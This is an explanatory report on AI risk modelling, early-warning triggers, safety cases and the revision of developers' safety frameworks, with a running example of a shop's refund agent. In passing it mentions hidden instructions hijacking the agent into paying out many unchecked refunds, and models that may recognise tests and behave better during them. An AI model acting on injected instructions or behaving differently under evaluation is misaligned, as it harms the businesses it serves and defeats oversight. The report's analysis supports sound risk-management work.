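*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Its scenarios are narrower than the ones planners write about 2030. Each follows a single chain of events from a hazard to a harm, while a world like the shop's "Perfect fakes" could contain dozens of them. A complete chain includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in order, the safeguards that might stop them and the final harm.

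For requirement A, the shop could write this chain:

1. Hazard: a thief wants refunds that belong to other customers.
2. Conditions: the thief knows what a customer ordered and may have a recording of the customer's voice.
3. Events: the thief phones as the customer, gets past the voice check and claims a refund.
4. Safeguards: the voice check and, above 200 euros, the reviewer.
5. Harm: the shop pays the thief.

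Suppose impostors call 40 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time when they use their own voices, mostly by talking staff into skipping the check, and 50% of the time when they use cloned voices.

| | Clones in 5% of impostor calls | Clones in 60% of impostor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with ordinary voices | 38 × 0.02 = 0.76 | 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 |
| Successes with cloned voices | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 24 × 0.5 = 12 |
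| Total per year | about 2 | about 12 |

Successes rise from about 2 to about 12 a year because a larger share of impostors use clones. The number of impostors and the quality of the clones stay the same. At 400 euros per refund, the yearly loss grows from about 700 euros to 4,900, nearly as much as the login codes would cost.

The model can also help in choosing between defences. When clones are rare, training staff well enough to halve the success rate of ordinary impostors prevents 0.38 thefts a year, and a detector that halves the success rate of clones prevents 0.5, so they are almost equally useful. Once clones make up 60% of the calls, the training prevents 0.16 thefts a year and the detector prevents 6.

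Touzet and colleagues object that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what models can do. A capability score is only one input to a risk model. If the shop learns that half of all clones pass its check, it still doesn't know how many thieves will use clones or how much money they will take.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers have several ways to lay out the steps. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards through its possible causes, recording whether one cause is enough or several have to occur together. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.

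In a fault tree, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm deserve attention first. No reviewer sees the shop's refund claims of up to 200 euros, so a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Either a thief gets past the voice check or a hidden instruction hijacks the agent. For a larger refund, a thief on the phone has to get past both the voice check and the reviewer.

The chances of those two failures can't simply be multiplied, because the stress test found that the reviewer trusts the voice check. Suppose half of all clones pass the voice check. If the reviewer approves 80% of the fraudulent claims from callers who have passed it, the thief's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Using the reviewer's 20% approval rate for fraudulent claims in general would give only 10%. Touzet and colleagues note that published risk estimates tend to overlook such dependencies.

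Harm can occur even when every part of a system works as designed. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts look for such cases by examining who controls what and what information they have when they act. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure while the person who could overrule it is delayed. The shop has a similar weakness if its agent pays refunds all night and the manager reads the alerts only in the morning.

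### Estimating with little data

The shop has never had a year in which 60% of impostors used clones, so its estimates have to come partly from judgement. Touzet and colleagues recommend asking a varied group of experts, using a formal procedure such as Delphi, and recording ranges instead of single numbers. If the share of calls with clones could be anywhere from 20 to 90% and their success rate from 30 to 80%, the shop should expect between 3 and 29 thefts a year. A Monte Carlo simulation shows which totals in that range are more likely by drawing a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and counting how often each total comes up.

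Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining judgement with new data. Suppose the experts expect half of all clones to pass, and are as sure of this as if they had seen 5 out of 10 pass. Staff then test 20 clones, and 16 pass. The new estimate is (5 + 16) ÷ (10 + 20) = 70%, which raises the expected number of thefts from about 12 to about 17.

These figures can look more trustworthy than they are, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight. Some organisations prefer broad categories. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues still favour numbers, partly because others can check them against later evidence and correct them.

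Rough numbers are enough for the shop to set priorities. Even at the bottom of both ranges, clones account for 2.4 of the 3 thefts, so the shop should deal with clones first whichever estimate is right.

### Pricing disasters that have never happened

A risk model leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose finding more of these harms with a routine borrowed from American terrorism insurance. The government's insurance programme sends insurers a detailed scenario of an invented attack and asks how much it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing north-east. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

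Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI disasters, in six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes one detailed story of a disaster.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined disasters.
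5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, where the frequency, λ, is the number of events divided by the number of years observed, and the severity, ξ, is the average loss per event. If the shop has had 6 thefts in 3 years and lost 2,400 euros in total, λ is 2, ξ is 400 euros and the expected loss is 800 euros a year.

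This method gives a frequency of zero for anything that has never happened, which is far too reassuring. A common rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in T years, its true frequency could still be as high as 3 ÷ T per year. Three years without a large theft are compatible with an average of one a year.

The shop could instead estimate the expected loss from a scenario in its stress test, in which a hijacked agent pays out 100 refunds of 199 euros in one night. If the staff put the chance of this at 10% a year, the expected loss is 0.1 × 19,900 = 1,990 euros a year, more than twice the 800 euros a year that the shop loses to actual thefts.

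Carpenter and colleagues also calculate the error for an analyst who never speculates but happens to notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. The error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ. If π is a quarter, the analyst misses three quarters of the 1,990 euros and estimates a total of about 1,300 euros a year instead of 2,790.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the formula measures the error against the speculators' own estimate. Leaving out some losses will give a smaller total, but if the story frightened the underwriters too much, the analyst who ignored it could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random mistakes in the estimated losses, which make the total less certain without changing its average, and they acknowledge that underwriters can be "hyperanxious". If two stories describe the same theft in different words, the total would also include it twice.

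One of their safeguards is to keep the people who write the scenarios independent of the people who estimate their probabilities. That is sensible given Tetlock's finding that experts who worked through a scenario came to think its outcome more likely. In the shop, the employee who thinks up a possible fraud shouldn't also estimate its probability.

Speculating helps most in the early rounds if other analysts gradually notice the same dangers anyway. There will always be disasters that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people with a long list of possible disasters may forget this.

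### From thresholds to pathways

A risk estimate leads to action only if somebody has decided how much risk is too much. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards are required. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators set this level in advance and compare developers' risk models with it.

Suppose the shop will tolerate 6 successful impostor calls a year. If s is the share of calls with clones, the shop reaches that limit when 40 × (0.5s + 0.02(1 − s)) = 6, which gives s = 27%, or about 11 calls a year. The shop can't easily track how many calls use clones, because staff don't notice the ones that succeed. The share of freshly made clones that pass the shop's own check, which it already chose for its register, is a better signpost.

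In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning around such limits, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal. A dyke fails at a certain water level, and the scenarios only affect when the water reaches it. Planners then draw a map, similar to a metro map, that shows which measures they could switch to at each of these points and which early choices would rule out later ones. If the shop signs a five-year contract for a detector, for example, it may not be able to afford login codes when the detector stops working.

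London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, takes a similar approach. The planners considered rises in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres by 2100. Building for the worst case immediately would have been extremely expensive and quite possibly unnecessary, so they listed measures for different amounts of rise. They found the level at which each measure would no longer be enough, then worked back from when the water would reach that level to allow time to plan and build the next one. The Environment Agency monitors indicators such as sea level, river flow and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. A 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

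The Barrier has the same weakness as the shop's reviewer. It works well each time it closes, but frequent closures wear it out and leave less time for maintenance. It closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of high river flows.

London has decades of warning because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year, whereas the shop may have months. The shop's trigger therefore depends heavily on how fast the signpost is changing and how long the shop needs to prepare.

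### When to start preparing

If a signpost grows by doubling at a steady rate, the shop can calculate its trigger:

trigger = failing level × 2^(−(preparation time + time between checks) ÷ doubling time)

The shop must start preparing early enough to finish before the requirement fails. It adds the time between checks to the preparation time because the signpost could pass the trigger just after one check, and nobody would notice until the next.

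Requirement C fails when more than 60 large refunds a day need approval. Suppose there are now 15 a day and the number doubles every 4 months. Adding an automated check would take 6 months, and the shop looks at the figures once a month, so the trigger is the number expected 7 months before it reaches 60. That is 60 × 2^(−7/4), or about 18 a day. At this growth rate, the signpost will reach the trigger in about one month, and the requirement will fail in about eight.

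When a reviewer can handle 60 cases a day and only 18 are arriving, a manager may find it hard to believe that it is time to act, which is a good reason to agree on the trigger beforehand.

The trigger depends strongly on the doubling time:

| Cases double every | Requirement C fails in | Trigger (cases a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 33 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 18 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 |
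| 2 months | 4 months | 5 |

At 15 cases a day, the shop has already passed the trigger in the last two rows. If cases double every three months, it can just finish in time by starting today. If they double every two months, it will finish two months late.

The shop can't estimate the doubling time reliably from a single month's growth. A rise from 12.6 to 15 cases a day in a month suggests doubling every four months, but random variation could produce the same figures if the true doubling time were three months or nearly seven. The shop should use several months of data and, if it is still unsure, choose the trigger for the faster rate.

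Preparing faster helps more than checking more often. Weekly checks raise the trigger only from 18 to about 20. If the shop negotiates the contract now, so it can install the automated check in three months, the trigger rises to 30 and the shop can wait much longer before committing.

The failing level should also allow for daily variation. An average of 60 cases a day would overload the reviewer on almost half of all days. If claims arrive independently, the average has to stay below 45 to limit overload to about 1 day in 75. The trigger is then 13 a day, and the shop should already have started.

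The rule doesn't work for threats that arrive suddenly. The success rate of hidden instructions may stay low for a year and then jump when someone publishes a new attack. For requirement B, the shop could use success against a frontier model as its trigger and treat the 3 to 12 months before open-weight models catch up as its lead time. If the shop needs six months to prepare, that warning might come three months too late, so it should do part of the work before the trigger.

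### False alarms and late alarms

A low trigger gives the shop more time to prepare but causes more false alarms. The shop can avoid some of these without moving the trigger by using a monthly average instead of daily counts. When the true average is 15 cases a day, about one day in four will have 18 or more by chance, but a monthly average would almost never reach 18 by chance. The monthly average lags behind the current level by about half a month, so the shop should add that lag to its preparation time.

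Other false alarms occur because growth stops soon after the trigger is reached, as might happen if customers lose interest in AI assistants. Suppose preparing costs 4,000 euros and an overloaded reviewer would cost 40,000. Preparing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that growth will continue, so the shop could have nine false alarms for every real one and still break even. In practice it can tolerate fewer, because staff who have seen several false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously.

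Using two triggers can make a mistake less expensive. At 13 cases a day, the shop could ask suppliers for prices and choose a supplier, which costs little and shortens the remaining preparation. It would sign the contract only at a higher trigger, calculated from the shorter preparation time.

Governments find it harder to estimate the harm from acting too late or too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, describes the harm from acting late as vivid and easy to attribute, since everyone would see that a dangerous system had no safeguards. The harm from acting early is spread out and easy to overlook. Rules can favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The review also warns that people can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to an extreme catastrophe.

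RAND's review proposes two triggers for governments. If AI can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. Two weeks of work is one doubling beyond the length of the tasks in METR's November measurement, so models could reach the software trigger in early 2027. The research trigger is harder to apply, because people can disagree about when a task counts as substantially automated.

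The review nevertheless advises against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, and the best response depends on unforeseen circumstances. RAND's triggers therefore start a reassessment of the assumptions and leave the response open.

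That caution makes sense for a national policy, but it lets people who don't want to act explain away every warning. A government could set itself a deadline without fixing its response in advance, for example by promising to publish a decision and its reasons within 60 days of the trigger. The shop can safely be stricter, because it knows what it will do at 18 cases a day and can cancel the work if claims fall.

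The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. RAND's review recommends triggering security measures once AI has demonstrated an ability, before that ability is widely available. Help for workers can wait for observed job losses, but governments need to set up the retraining and benefit systems years earlier because they take so long to prepare.

### Estimated dates under the EU code

Some AI developers have promised, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to estimate when they will reach their next threshold. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

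Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define tiers for the most serious risks. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template for safety frameworks (2025) includes a section for these estimates.

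A range or distribution is much more useful than a single date. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build the safeguards for the next tier, and estimates a 10% chance of reaching that tier by December 2027 and a 50% chance by December 2028. If it starts building them in March 2028, nine months before the later date, it has about a 50% chance of being late. Starting in March 2027 reduces that to about 10%.

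The chapter also requires signatories to run quick tests at trigger points they choose themselves, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or the number of people with access. Including inference compute is valuable because limits on training compute alone miss the gains from inference compute.

The code allows companies to base their estimates on forecasts made jointly with other developers. At a meeting in March 2026, signatories considered combining their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling could help companies share expectations without revealing their individual plans, and averages of several forecasts are often more accurate than single ones. CADE's summary of the next meeting, on 17 July, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety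 and copyright obligations*, contains nothing about pooled forecasts.

An average could also mislead regulators, because the public is at risk as soon as any one company reaches a dangerous tier. If five companies each estimate a 20% chance of reaching it within a year, the average is 20%, but the chance that at least one does is 67% if their chances are independent. Because the companies use similar methods and hardware, the true figure is probably between 20% and 67%. A pooled estimate should therefore state the chance that at least one company reaches the tier, and the companies would have to define the tier in the same way.

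### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's progress. It applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the speed-up. During 2026, Anthropic and METR, which reviewed its risk reports, disagreed about how close the threshold was.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. By August, Anthropic had redefined its thresholds in more detail, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In its new public report, Anthropic described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI.

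*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

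On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

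*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's separate assessment of the speed-up, which took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR's main estimate was a factor of about 2, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

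These results make it very hard to tell by observation whether Anthropic has passed a factor of 2. The answer also depends on whether the factor measures overall progress or only AI's contribution to it. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is below the threshold.

Like the shop's trigger of 18 cases a day, acting on expected progress is therefore sensible, because waiting for a clear measurement would use up the time needed to prepare. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the risk of a false alarm seems modest.

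The timing is less reassuring because, if the July models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared the threshold met. At the latest pace, that is enough time for the length of tasks AI can finish to double.

Outsiders also can do little to check an expectation, particularly because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. An independent measurement would help only if the company and the evaluator agreed on the method beforehand. Results range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so whoever chooses it afterwards can largely decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

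## Revising a developer's safety case and safety framework

When a signpost reaches its trigger, the AI developer has to update its safety case or safety framework as well as its system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do at each threshold. A failed assumption in a safety case is fairly easy to trace if the developer wrote it down. A change to a framework is harder to judge because the developer writes the rules it has to follow.

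### Finding the claims that fall

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. If each claim also has a date and an assumption beside it, a failed assumption leads straight to the claims that need new evidence. The invented shop's case for requirement C, under which a person approves every refund above 200 euros, could include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Date | Assumption |
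|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reviewer has time to check every large refund | An average of 15 cases a day | 30 November 2026 | Customers file their own claims |
| 2. The reviewer spots most false claims | The reviewer missed 2 of the 20 fakes that colleagues slipped in | 12 November 2026 | Thieves' fakes resemble the colleagues' fakes |
| 3. Serious fraud involves single refunds above 200 euros | Two years of fraud records | 30 June 2026 | Splitting a fraud into small claims is too much work |

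If customers' AI agents start to file claims in bulk, claim 1 loses its support, although the average of 15 is still correct for November. Claim 2 weakens too, because the reviewer had 32 minutes for each case in that test and may miss far more fakes with eight. The shop should therefore record which claims depend on each other.

Developers' own cases are much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models (models with goals their developer didn't intend) into eight numbered claims and lists its limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the sub-claim that relies on Anthropic's alignment tests would be among the first to need new evidence, because a model that recognises a test can behave better during it.

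Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why safety cases for AI need more upkeep than those for aircraft or reactors. Engineers design an aircraft to a detailed specification, so its safety case mostly stays settled until the next design change. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after release. A company that builds on another company's model may also receive an update without notice.

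### Keeping the case valid through updates

For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution pattern". Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and it needs four kinds of support:

- **Change control:** the developer followed a formal procedure for the update and can reverse it.
- **Comparison:** the new version isn't significantly worse than the old one on safety tests.
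- **Monitoring:** running measures stay within limits that the developer set beforehand.
- **Approval:** records show who re-examined the safety case and accepted it.

All the evidence needs a timestamp and a link to the model version it came from. Otherwise a developer could easily keep citing a good result from a model it no longer uses.

The running measures are called safety performance indicators. Each one tests a claim while the system is in use, whereas a signpost tracks an assumption, often about the outside world. For claim 2, colleagues could slip in 20 fakes every month and set the limit at 4 misses. A reviewer who misses 10% on average would exceed the limit by chance in about 4% of months, while one who had started to miss 30% would exceed it in about 75%. Whenever a reviewer exceeded the limit, the shop would have to re-examine the claim, even if it hadn't yet lost any money.

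The comparison between each version and its predecessor is the weakest support. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hidden instructions succeed against the first version of the shop's agent, and each update lets 3 more through. No single rise is statistically significant, but after five updates 25 succeed, well above the limit in requirement B. The shop needs to test each version against the original limit as well as against its predecessor.

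Comparisons between an AI system and the process it replaces also go out of date. Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. On 200 artificial bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. This supports the claim that the new arrangement is no worse, but gives little support to the claim that it is better. If the supplier replaces GPT-4o, the government has to repeat the trial, even if its own staff have changed nothing.

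A more serious gap is that the pattern starts with an update to the system, but the shop's voice check became unsafe without one. A developer can close this gap by treating a failed assumption in its register like an update and going through the same four steps.

### Medical software and nuclear plants

American regulators had to deal with frequent updates once medical devices began to use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any significant change to a device. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, it can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it, and its possible benefits and risks. For example, a company could later retrain its tumour-detection software for a new scanner, as long as the software still found a stated share of tumours.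 Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

AI developers could usefully copy the medical device practice of agreeing on the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. However, a medical device has a stated use, and its maker can list most of the changes it expects to make, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't write a plan for abilities it hasn't discovered yet.

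Nuclear safety offers a precedent for reviewing systems that haven't changed. In many countries, including Britain and France, operators review each plant about every ten years against current standards and knowledge, not only those that applied when it was built. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years, using the safety goals of the newest reactor design as a reference. The operator had to improve the old reactors but didn't have to make them fully match the new design. A review like this would have caught the problem with the shop's voice check, because it takes place even when the system hasn't changed.

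Ten years between reviews is much too long for AI. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI can finish would double 17 times in that period. Nuclear regulators also sometimes review reactors ahead of schedule. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European countries began checking their reactors against extreme earthquakes, floods and power failures within months. AI developers also need both a fixed schedule and extra reviews after a surprise. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut until the operator has made the required changes, but this power is harder to copy in AI because developers mostly review themselves.

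### Who revises a framework, and how new risks get in

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It issued four revisions between April and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

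Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the threshold for AI-accelerated research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at other times. Roughly once a year, a separate outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

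*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that other companies' arrangements vary widely. Microsoft commits to reviewing its framework every six months. At OpenAI, a board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind named three councils in an earlier version of its framework but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

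Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken mostly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention a subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75, 90 or 100% for increasingly complete commitments. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may". The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

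Five of the criteria bear directly on whether a framework can keep up with new technology:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Most at 10% or less |
| Adds newly found risks to its risk models | Meta, 75% | Most at 10% or less |
| Watches for outside changes that raise the risk | Google DeepMind, 50%; Meta, 25% | All at 10% or less |
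| States what its protections against loss of control assume | Google DeepMind, 50% | Most at 10% or less |
| Sets measurable limits for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% | |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who has to anticipate new technology, because most companies commit to tracking what their own models can do, but not what attackers can do or how cheaply. On the last row, the shop's requirement B is more specific than any of the 12 frameworks, because it allows at most 1 success in 100 test attacks.

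Meta scored well on new risks because it describes regular workshops for finding threats and is willing to add new categories of risk. But it adds a risk only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier. OpenAI promised a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk in its first framework, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the current one.

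The scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and xAI got credit for its commitments although it had released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its framework, so they don't cover the large rewrite that followed.

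### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, since the first version, this had meant Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with one set of measures that it plans to take whatever its rivals do and another that it thinks the whole industry should take. It no longer promises to take the second set if other developers don't.

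Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its safety framework. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

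The last reason is the strongest. A company that can't meet its own requirement must stop work indefinitely, break its promise or change the requirement. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option as contrary to the policy's purpose. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, since Anthropic had already shown that it could apply stricter safeguards while still unsure. Slow government action is a reason to expect less help, but it doesn't make a model any safer.

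Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. Both apply once it has, or in one case will soon have, a model past its research threshold. It will delay as needed if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

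In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive has since called for laws that limit the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but describes voluntary first steps by Anthropic.

### Justified or convenient?

Critics argue that developers keep a requirement while it is easy to meet and loosen it once it becomes burdensome. Parts of Anthropic's record could support this criticism. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to stop. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold, and two weeks later it rewrote its safety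 framework.

Other companies have loosened their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind now lets itself consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every company measures itself against the others, then when one lowers its standards, the others' standards fall too.

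The usual reply is that a pause by one developer achieves little if its rivals continue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that a pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

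Whether that is right depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, this falls to 7.8%. But if the pause makes the others hurry, and their individual risk rises to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. Nobody has measured how rivals would react, so neither side can settle the argument with evidence. The reply also applies only to pauses. A company that monitors its models more carefully reduces its own risk without falling behind, unless the monitoring is very expensive.

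Outsiders can judge a revision better by asking a few questions about it:

- Did the developer record the reason before the requirement became expensive?
- Is the new evidence about the danger, or only about the cost?
- Does another safeguard now cover the same danger?
- Did anyone approve the change who doesn't gain from it?
- Can outsiders compare the old and new wording?

The longer evaluation interval does poorly on the third question. Rushed tests are a problem, but Anthropic could have started them earlier, and a model can gain many abilities in three extra months. The change on insiders is better supported by evidence. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that worked on the released model than through theft by an employee. That argument is about the danger, and other experts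 can check it, but the timing of the change gives reason for suspicion.

Anthropic was open about the February rewrite, publishing its reasons and both versions. But regular risk reports are a weaker safeguard than the commitment to pause that they replaced, because they let outsiders see a danger sooner without stopping a company from going ahead. The change is easiest to justify for safeguards that no company could build alone, and much harder for those that Anthropic could build but might not finish in time, since a pause would have provided that time.

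Anthropic has also promised to try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it misses them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how it records a goal it has met. The goal was to find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The entry gives the date of the goal (19 February 2026), the target date (1 January 2027), the completion date (6 October 2026) and the comparison behind the result. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting this goal early doesn't show what the company will do when it misses one.

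### The shop's revision record

The shop could shorten the reviewer's queue today by raising the limit for human approval from 200 to 400 euros. This would be a convenient revision, because it would save work and leave more fraud unchecked. A better revision starts from the assumptions that are failing:

| Entry | Requirement C, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Old requirement | A person approves every refund above 200 euros |
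| What changed | A person also approves any refund that takes a customer's total for 30 days above 200 euros. The agent can pay at most 2,000 euros a day in refunds that nobody has checked. The reviewer no longer sees the result of the voice check. Cases left at the end of the day wait until the next. An automated check will sort the cases from 1 June 2027 |
| Assumptions in doubt | Serious fraud involves single large refunds; at most 60 cases a day need checking |
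| Evidence | In the stress test, a hijacked agent could pay 100 refunds of 199 euros unseen. Cases average 15 a day and double about every four months |
| Rejected option | Raising the limit to 400 euros |
| Proposed by | The refunds manager |
| Approved by | The owner, after an outside accountant had tried to get round the new rules |
| Indicator | The reviewer misses at most 4 of 20 planted fakes a month |
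| Next review due | 1 March 2027, or at once if cases grow faster than expected, the indicator passes its limit or the supplier changes the agent's model |

If the new rule on customers' totals adds one case a day, the daily average will start at 16 and reach 45, the highest level at which overload stays rare, in about 6.0 months instead of 6.3. The automated check is due in six months, which leaves no spare time if the supplier is late, so the shop should train a second reviewer by May.

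## Revising laws and codes of practice

Anthropic revised its safety framework four times between April and July 2026. A legislature can't work at that speed, so a law needs a way to update the parts that depend on technology. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update the Act's best-known number, a threshold for training compute, but the Commission hasn't done so yet.

### What the EU's compute threshold was meant to track

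The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, official text), regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

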